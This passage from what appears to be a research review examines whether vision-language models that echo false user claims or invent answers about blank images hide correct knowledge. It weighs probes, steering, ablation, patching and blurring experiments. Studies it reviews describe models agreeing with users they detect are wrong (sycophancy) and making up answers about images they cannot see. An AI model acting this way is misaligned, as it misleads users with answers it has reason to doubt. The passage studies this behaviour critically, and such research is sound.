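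A model may also perceive the image well enough but fail to compare it with the claim. Cheng and colleagues gave a small language model each report together with an image classifier's scores for nine findings, so the model didn't have to process the image itself. It classified only about half of the pairs correctly before training, and 98.5% after training on 1,816 examples. The model has 1.5 billion parameters, which makes it much smaller than InternVL2, but the result shows that a missing contradiction doesn't have to come from poor image perception or concealment.

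### How much does a failed intervention tell us?

How strongly this result counts against a hidden answer depends on how likely steering was to reveal one if it existed. Suppose there is a 50% chance of concealment before the experiment, and steering never creates a contradiction that wasn't there. If steering would reveal a concealed contradiction 90% of the time, a failure lowers the probability of concealment from 50% to 9%. If it would work only 20% of the time, the probability falls only slightly, to 44%.

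The InternVL2 experiment is probably closer to the second case. Apart from the problem with the vector, the steering began only at layer 25, by which point much of the decision may already have been made. The steering may also have been too weak. At most 3.4% of the steered answers were unusable, so it could have been stronger before the model's language broke down.

Most importantly, the experiment included no case in which steering was known to work. Eldagla and colleagues could have paired a chest X-ray with a report about a broken ankle and found a vector that makes InternVL2 output CONTRADICTS. If that vector then failed on the subtler false reports, the failure would be informative. They did steer the true pairings as a control, and this also produced no contradictions, but the control could only have been useful if steering the false pairings had produced some.

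Counting verdicts also misses any change too small to alter a verdict. In an invented example, the score for CONTRADICTS is 9 points below the score for SUPPORTS on true pairings and 6 points below on false ones. The scores separate true from false pairings well, but the model never answers CONTRADICTS, even when a vector adds 4 points to that score. Eldagla and colleagues suggest that future work examine the scores. Lotfinia and colleagues did this for LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model that answered "yes" to every question whatever X-ray it was shown. Its probability of answering "yes" hardly depended on whether the finding was present (AUC 0.527), so in this case the constant answer hid little knowledge.

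The samples are also too small to rule out a low success rate. Zhang's patches corrected 0 of 50 errors in LLaVA-1.5, and Zhang gives a 95% upper limit of 7.1% for the true success rate. If Eldagla and colleagues steered 59 pairs, the corresponding limit is about 6%.

A different intervention may also succeed where the first one failed. In Zhang's study, adding LLaVA's middle-layer word scores to its final ones corrected 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers. It corrected none of the 51 wrong "yes" answers, which is expected because the middle layers favour "yes". Pan and colleagues' experiments on InternVL3 are a better example, because redirecting attention restored many answers where a steering vector had brought no gain. Anyone who had tried only the vector might have concluded that these answers could not be restored.

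The failed steering is evidence against a simple version of concealment, in which InternVL2 already stores a contradiction and steering along the average difference would make the model state it. It doesn't rule out a contradiction stored in another direction, or one that the model uses at an earlier layer.

### Noticing that an image is blank

The opposite mistake is to infer hidden knowledge too easily. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) correct an example of this mistake in their own work. They asked nine models 1,000 questions each and, instead of adding a false claim, replaced the image with a black one, so the model should say that it can't see anything. They call it "visual sycophancy" when a model registers the black image, changes its output because of it and still makes up an answer. To test whether the model registers the image, they check whether the black image makes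 sentences such as "The image is completely black" more probable.

Earlier versions of the paper tested for a made-up answer by checking whether the model's own response was more probable than a fixed refusal sentence. But a model's own response is nearly always more probable than a sentence somebody else wrote. The test labeled 6,827 of the 6,828 cases that reached it as sycophancy, including 4,299 in which the model had refused to answer. Qwen3-VL-32B made up answers for only 1.1% of the black images, yet 98.9% of its cases were labeled as sycophancy.

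Hong and Quan now classify each case by the model's actual answer. With this change, the share of cases counted as visual sycophancy fell from 75.9% to 28.1%, and the share counted as proper refusals rose from zero to 47.8%. Sycophancy rates differed widely between models, with 71.8% in Pixtral-12B and 0.9% in Qwen3-VL-32B.

The wrong labels probably also undermined an attempt to reduce sycophancy. Hong and Quan had trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to avoid its black-image responses in cases that the old rule called sycophantic. In the main evaluation, about two thirds of the model's cases with this label were actually refusals, so the training probably penalised many of the responses it should have encouraged. Afterwards, the model made up answers for 99.7% of black images, up from 45.8%. Hong and Quan think it memorised the preferred texts, but the penalty on refusals would be a simpler explanation.

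Hong and Quan also narrowed their claim about probes. A probe could tell a black image from a real one at least 99% of the time at every layer, while a control with random labels stayed at chance. This shows that the models encode whether the image is black, but Hong and Quan no longer say it shows that the models preserve the evidence needed for the answer and fail to use it. A model can detect that an image is black without being able to find the car in a normal one.

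In both studies, the probe could succeed by detecting something other than the answer the model got wrong. In one, it may have detected the type of report, and in the other, it detected a blank picture. A probe can support a claim of hidden knowledge only if it detects the disputed fact, such as the colour of a particular car, and we know how often it errs.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, come much closer to this. They probe image tokens for an object and its correct colour, material or shape, with an AUC of 0.95 in LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. To allow for the probe's mistakes, they also run it on pictures altered to make the object harder to see. Suppose the probe detects no evidence in 20% of the model's errors, and in 80% of the same pictures after blurring. If it would detect none at least 80% of the time when the evidence is truly missing,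 then errors with missing evidence make up at most 20/80, or 25%, of the total, and the evidence was present in at least 75%.

By this method, at least 77.5% of LLaVA's errors and 61.0% of Qwen's occurred even though the model had encoded the relevant evidence. Veikherman and colleagues then increased the models' attention to the object, which corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it hadn't. The X-ray study doesn't link its probe to an intervention in this way. However, none of these errors involved a false claim, and the probe reads only image tokens, which a later claim can't change.

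## Does a restored answer show that perception was intact but suppressed?

A restored answer does not by itself show that perception was intact but suppressed. If the researcher has ruled out guessing and added nothing that contains the answer, it shows that the misled model could still access the correct information. Showing that this information was suppressed would need further evidence, and the results of an experiment with blurred photographs fit competition between image and text better than suppression.

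### The argument in five steps

In the red car example, the argument for suppression goes like this:

1. Without the false claim, the model answers "red".
2. With the claim, it answers "blue".
3. An intervention that adds no information about this photograph brings "red" back.
4. So the misled run contained the information that the car is red.
5. So the model perceived the car correctly, and something suppressed its answer.

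Step 4 follows only if nothing but the photograph could have supplied "red". Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4 alone, because "red" may have been one of several candidates in the misled run, and the model may never have settled on it.

### Did the first answer come from the image?

A correct answer to the neutral prompt may be a guess, as many of the answers about pathology images probably were, or it may come from a memorised prior. For example, a model can answer that a fire engine in a photograph is "red" without using the picture, and an intervention that later brings "red" back may only be restoring that prior.

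The usual control is to ask the neutral question again with a black image. Hong and Quan measure how much this changes the model's predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over all possible next words w:

D = Σ P_image(w) log [P_image(w) / P_black(w)]

D is 0 if the model makes the same prediction with and without the picture. In an invented example, the model gives "red" a probability of 95% for the photograph of a fire engine and 90% for the black image. If we count all other words as one outcome, D is 0.02. For the car, the probability of "red" falls from 95% with the photograph to 20% with the black image, and D is 1.34.

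Hong and Quan average D over the 30% of answer positions where it is largest. In 18.6% of their cases, the models registered the black image but this average was at most 1, so their answers hardly depended on the picture. That percentage isn't much of a finding, because they set the threshold close to the lowest quarter of all scores. The method is still useful for choosing examples, since a researcher can drop every photograph whose question the model answers correctly with a black image.

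### What did the intervention add?

Step 3 is where most patching experiments fail. The table compares what different interventions bring into the misled run.

| Intervention | What it brings in | Could it have supplied "red"? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch from the neutral run on the same photograph | Activations from a run that answered "red" | Yes |
| Vector built from this question's right answer | The right answer | Yes |
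| Fixed vector built from other photographs | An average difference between two sets of examples | Only if the average favours "red" |
| Switching off attention heads | Nothing | No, but "red" may be the next-best guess |
| More attention to the image | Nothing | No, but "red" may be the next-best guess |

A patch from the neutral run is specific to the example and comes from a run that already contains the answer, "red", so it can't show that the misled run still contained that answer. It can show where the false claim takes effect.

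A fixed vector gives better evidence that perception was intact, because it is the same for every photograph. The vector in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* contrasts recoloured objects with ordinary ones, so it doesn't encode that a particular banana is blue. But it may well encode that an object has an unusual colour, which is a strong hint when every test object has one.

Ablation adds nothing, but it can make the model drop "blue" and fall back on a guess. How much this matters depends on the number of possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, a model that stops giving the wrong answer must give the right one, so a restored answer shows only that the model rejected the claim. With more options, a researcher can correct for guessing:

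truly restored = (r − g) / (1 − g)

Here r is the share of wrong answers that became right, and g is the share that would have become right by guessing. Suppose an ablation corrects 50% of the wrong answers to four-option questions. If it always rules out the claimed answer and the model guesses evenly among the other three, g is 33%, so only 25% of the wrong answers were truly restored. On a yes-or-no question, g is 100% and the formula gives 0/0, so we can't use the experiment to tell restored answers from guesses.

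Open-ended answers make g small, but not zero, because models don't guess evenly. For example, "red" is a better guess for a car than "purple". Researchers can measure g by running the misled prompt, with the intervention in place, on an image that doesn't show the answer.

### Changing the picture under the intervention

A black image is not ideal for estimating how a model would guess because, according to Hong and Quan, the Qwen3-VL models refuse to answer 93 to 98% of questions about one. Hong and Quan therefore also use random noise and unrelated photographs that contain none of the objects in the question.

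Swapping in a nearly identical picture is more informative. The researcher shows the model a green car instead of a red one, keeps the claim that the car is blue and applies the same intervention. If the model now answers "green", the colour came from the picture. If it still answers "red", the colour came from the intervention or from a prior.

A more targeted version of this swap replaces only the language model's stored information about the image, partway through an answer. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL-32B and drawings of coloured shapes in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026). They first asked which quarter of the drawing held a particular shape, such as the only red triangle, and supplied the correct reply themselves. The model then had to reason in writing about how many blue objects (always 0, 1 or 2) that quarter contained.

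At a chosen point in the reasoning, Osaka and colleagues replaced the image tokens' stored keys and values with those from a donor drawing, in which they had recoloured objects in that quarter to change the correct count. They left everything stored at the text tokens unchanged.

The swap shifted the model's answers towards the donor's count when it was made before the model had written down the colours it needed, but no shift was observed when it was made after the model had written enough to determine the count. Two controls support this result. Swapping in the drawing's own keys and values reproduced the original text exactly in all 59 cases checked. Recolouring an object in a different quarter lowered accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. A swap that merely disrupted the model would also not be expected to shift answers towards the donor's particular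 count.

A swap that changes the answer in the expected way shows that the model depends on that content of the image at that point. Much less can be concluded from a swap that has no effect. In a related experiment, Osaka and colleagues stopped the model from attending to the image while it wrote its answer. When the model gave only the final answer, without reasoning, it lost no accuracy as long as the question tokens had been able to attend to the image, apparently because the information had already reached them. A swap at that stage would probably have had little effect too, even though the model had used the image. Osaka and colleagues warn that a null result doesn't show that the information is absent or unused, since other routes may compensate.

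This study didn't include false claims, but the same method would work for them. In the misled run on the red car, a researcher could swap in the keys and values from a picture of a green car before the model processes the claim and the question. If the score for "green" rises while the answer stays "blue", the picture still influences the misled run, even though it doesn't decide the answer.

### Present, used or treated as true

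Step 4 is that the information is present. When the claim comes after the image, causal attention guarantees that whatever the image tokens encoded in the neutral run is still there in the misled run, so a restored answer shows only that later layers can still access it. A stronger conclusion is that the model uses the information in the ordinary misled run, meaning that its scores would be different without it. The suppression reading requires even more, that the model treats "red" as the car's actual colour while it writes "blue".

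*Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (2026) tested a model on images with two readings, such as the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. For 50 of 69 images, features for both readings were active in the model's representation of the picture. The threshold was lenient, since by definition half of the control images that showed only the other reading would have passed it. But if the result holds, the model represented both readings of most of these images, so the presence of a reading isn't enough to determine which one the model took the picture to show.

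The study also tried to bring out each reading by steering. For images with a hidden face, steering raised the share of captions that gave one of the readings from 30% to 60%. For eight drawings that can be seen as either a young or an old woman, no steering strength produced a caption describing the woman as young or old, although features for both were active in seven of the drawings. The captions changed only in details such as the hair and the hat. Information can therefore be present even when an intervention fails to bring it out.

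Steering can also produce descriptions of things that aren't in the picture. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) trained probes to detect things such as people and traffic barrels, then steered models along the directions the probes had learned. In one street scene, this made a model describe two barrels where there was one. In another, a person disappeared from the description. The rest of each description remained accurate. The extra barrel isn't evidence that the model had detected a second one in the image. Likewise, when a vector makes a model say "red", the answer isn't evidence that the model already represented the object as red, even if the object is red.

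### Steering that works equally well in both directions

Pan and colleagues' method, which redirects the attention of 30 heads, is a good test case because it can steer towards either the image or the text. To steer towards the text, they raise the heads' attention to the false text and lower their attention to the image. The table compares the results on MC² in the two directions.

| Model | Image-consistent, unsteered (%) | Image-consistent, steered to image (%) | Text-consistent, unsteered (%) | Text-consistent, steered to text (%) |
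|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.3 | 79.5 | 42.2 | 86.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.7 | 59.8 | 55.3 | 80.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 33.5 | 61.0 | 54.6 | 84.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 30.1 | 51.7 | 56.8 | 86.0 |

Steering towards the text left Qwen3-VL with only 1.3% image-consistent answers. If restoring the image's answer proved that the model had believed that answer and suppressed it, then steering it to the text's answer would prove the same about that one. The model can't have believed both about the same photograph. The simpler explanation is that both answers were available and these heads influence which one the model gives.

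CorrelationQA, another benchmark in the same study, uses misleading pictures, so the correct answer comes from the text. Steering Qwen3-VL towards the image reduced its correct answers from 51.2% to 9.9%. The same intervention restores correct answers on MC², so it controls which source the model's answer comes from.

The restored answers still show that the model could produce the answer the image supports. But evidence of suppressed knowledge would have to come from an intervention that favours the correct answer whether it comes from the image or the user's claim. The d′ measure can test for this when some of the claims are true.

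### Can an intervention open a route the model doesn't use?

"Suppressed" also implies that the intervention unblocks the model's normal route from image to answer. It might instead open a route that the model never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction of an activation instead of all of it.

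Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. It computes three hidden numbers and combines them:

h = (x, 0, x)
output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is normally 0, so the input affects the output only through h₃. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The average of h₁ and h₂ is 0.5 for an input of 1 and 2.5 for an input of 5, so the patch adds 2 to each. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what an input of 5 would give. The patch produces this output without changing h₃, because the difference in h₁ between the two runs, which normally has no effect on the output, raises h₂ above 0.

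Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model must complete "John gave a book to" with the right name. They searched one feed-forward block for a direction that would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. Patching along that direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the entire block raised it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the block's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. They also found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

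Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard such effects as facts about how networks spread information over many numbers. They also note that the patches in GPT-2 changed at most 4.2% of its answers, which they would call a failure to find anything. They mainly argue that good directions also fail the test. In the copying network, removing the ineffective part of the h₃ direction leaves only 20% of its effect, even though h₃ carries the signal.

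The test doesn't work in the copying network. The misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect there, so it looks better than the good one. If the remaining part of each direction is rescaled to length 1, both keep their full effect. The comparison in GPT-2 is harder to dismiss, because patching one direction there had an effect that patching the whole block didn't.

For steering in vision-language models, this danger is probably small. Most of the vectors act on the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to the problem because everything that earlier layers compute at a position passes through it. In GPT-2, they patched a direction in the residual stream after removing its less relevant part, and the effect (127.5%) was about the same as that of patching the whole stream (123.6%).

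Whether a model normally relies on the direction a researcher steers still needs its own test. When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu switched off the connections that build up a direction for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-7B, the model's tendency to refuse collapsed. Restoring only the component along that direction recovered 94.2% of the loss. In a comparable test, the sycophancy direction accounted for less than a third of the effect. So a model can rely on a single direction for one behaviour and not for another, even when steering along either direction works.

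### What blurring the photograph shows

Suppression and competition predict different effects from blurring a photograph slightly. If the model reads the image and something then overrides the answer, blurring should affect the answer only as far as it makes the image harder to read. If the image and the text compete, blurring should have a much larger effect, because the evidence from the image has to outweigh strong support for a different answer.

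Suppose, for example, that "red" scores 8, the false text gives "blue" a score of 6, and every other colour scores 3. Blurring lowers the score for "red" to 5, which is still the highest score without the false text but is lower than the score for "blue" with it.

Pan and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL the MC² photographs at three levels of blur. The last column shows the predictions of the simplest suppression theory, in which the false text overrides the same share of correct readings at every level.

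| Blur | Image alone (%) | With false text (%) | Expected with a constant override (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Light | 84.1 | 40.0 | 46.5 |
| Medium | 77.4 | 14.1 | 42.8 |
| Heavy | 65.1 | 3.2 | 36.0 |

With heavy blur, the model could still answer almost two thirds of the questions from the image alone, but with the false text present it gave the image's answer only 3.2% of the time. If the text overrode the image at a constant rate, that figure would have been 36%. The larger drop is what we would expect if the image and the text compete.

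A suppression theory can explain the result if the override becomes more likely as the model becomes less sure of what it sees. But the outcome then depends on the relative strength of the evidence, which leaves little difference between suppression and competition. The experiment covers only one model, and its false statements came from supplied text. When the claim is the user's own, a tendency to please the user could also affect the answer.

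The study of relative uncertainty by Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The six models they tested followed the text less often as it became harder relative to the image. This analysis included only cases in which a model answered correctly from the image alone and from the text alone, so every case met the first condition of the argument for suppression. The models' choices still shifted gradually with the strength of each source. The pattern held both in cases with low overall uncertainty and in those with high overall uncertainty.

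They also looked at which answer each layer favoured. When either the image or the text was much easier than the other, the models settled on its answer in the early layers. When the two were closely matched, the favoured answer switched between the image's and the text's from layer to layer.

Suppression is often inferred when a middle layer favours "red", the colour in the image, but the final answer is "blue", as the user claimed. If the favoured answer keeps switching from layer to layer, some runs will show this pattern by chance, and others will favour "blue" in the middle and end with "red". A researcher who counts only the first kind will mistake chance reversals for suppression. The pattern is evidence of suppression only if reversals away from the image are clearly more common than reversals towards it in cases where the two answers are equally close.

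### The best case for suppression

In vision-language models, the strongest evidence comes from ablation. Switching off a few heads made models report the colour in the picture instead of the memorised one, and other heads counteracted false premises. The most ambitious argument comes from work on text in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, which claims that models detect a user's error but still agree. It supports this with results from twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

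The study ranked each model's attention heads by how differently they behaved when a user's opinion about a trivia question was wrong and when it was right. It also ranked them by how differently they behaved for false and true statements that no user had endorsed. The two rankings shared a median of 67% of their top heads, and 13 of 15 in Gemma-2-2B. Silencing the shared heads in that model raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging plain statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

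These heads don't simply react to opinions. Many of them were also active when users gave opinions on contested questions with no correct answer, but they wrote in an almost unrelated direction (cosine similarity below 0.14, compared with 0.43 to 0.81 between sycophancy and false statements).

The most persuasive evidence comes from training. Llama 3.3 70B has the same base weights as Llama 3.1 70B but newer post-training, and its sycophancy rate was 3.5% instead of 39%. The number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 of the top 72. In a controlled version, training against sycophancy lowered the rate from 28% to 2% in a Mistral model and from 52% to 28% in a Gemma model. A probe trained to detect users' errors remained about equally good at detecting false statements. The training seems to have changed how the models used this signal, since one would expect the signal itself to have changed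 if the models had been unable to tell that users were wrong.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that models know they are wrong when they agree with the user. Silencing the heads made the models more sycophantic, so these heads help a model resist the user. Restoring a suppressed answer would instead make a model that agreed with the user start to disagree.

The signal is also averaged over prompts with wrong and right opinions, whether or not the model agreed. Gemma resisted the user in 72% of cases, so the average could be strong even if the signal was weak or missing in the other 28%. It would help to compare the signal's strength when the model resists and when it gives in. If it is equally strong in both cases, something else must override it, which is the suppression reading. If it is weaker when the model gives in, competition explains the result.

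Silencing the heads also left the models' judgement of plain statements intact, which is odd because these heads are supposed to detect falsehood. Either the models have other means of judging, or the heads do something narrower than the title suggests. Qwen3-8B was at chance, with 50% accuracy before and after, so its result doesn't show whether silencing the heads affected its judgement. The paper uses "lying" only for a signal that separates true from false statements, without implying that the model knows or intends anything.

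Even in text, Chen and colleagues describe an alternative to suppression, in which the user's opinion makes the model copy information to the last token from the wrong option instead of the correct one. On this account, there is no finished correct answer to suppress.

The text result may not carry over to images. A model can recognise a false trivia answer from what it learned in training, but to recognise that "The car is blue" is false, it has to compare the sentence with the picture. Eldagla and colleagues trained a probe on chest X-rays to find a signal of this comparison, but it did no better than a rule that uses only the report.
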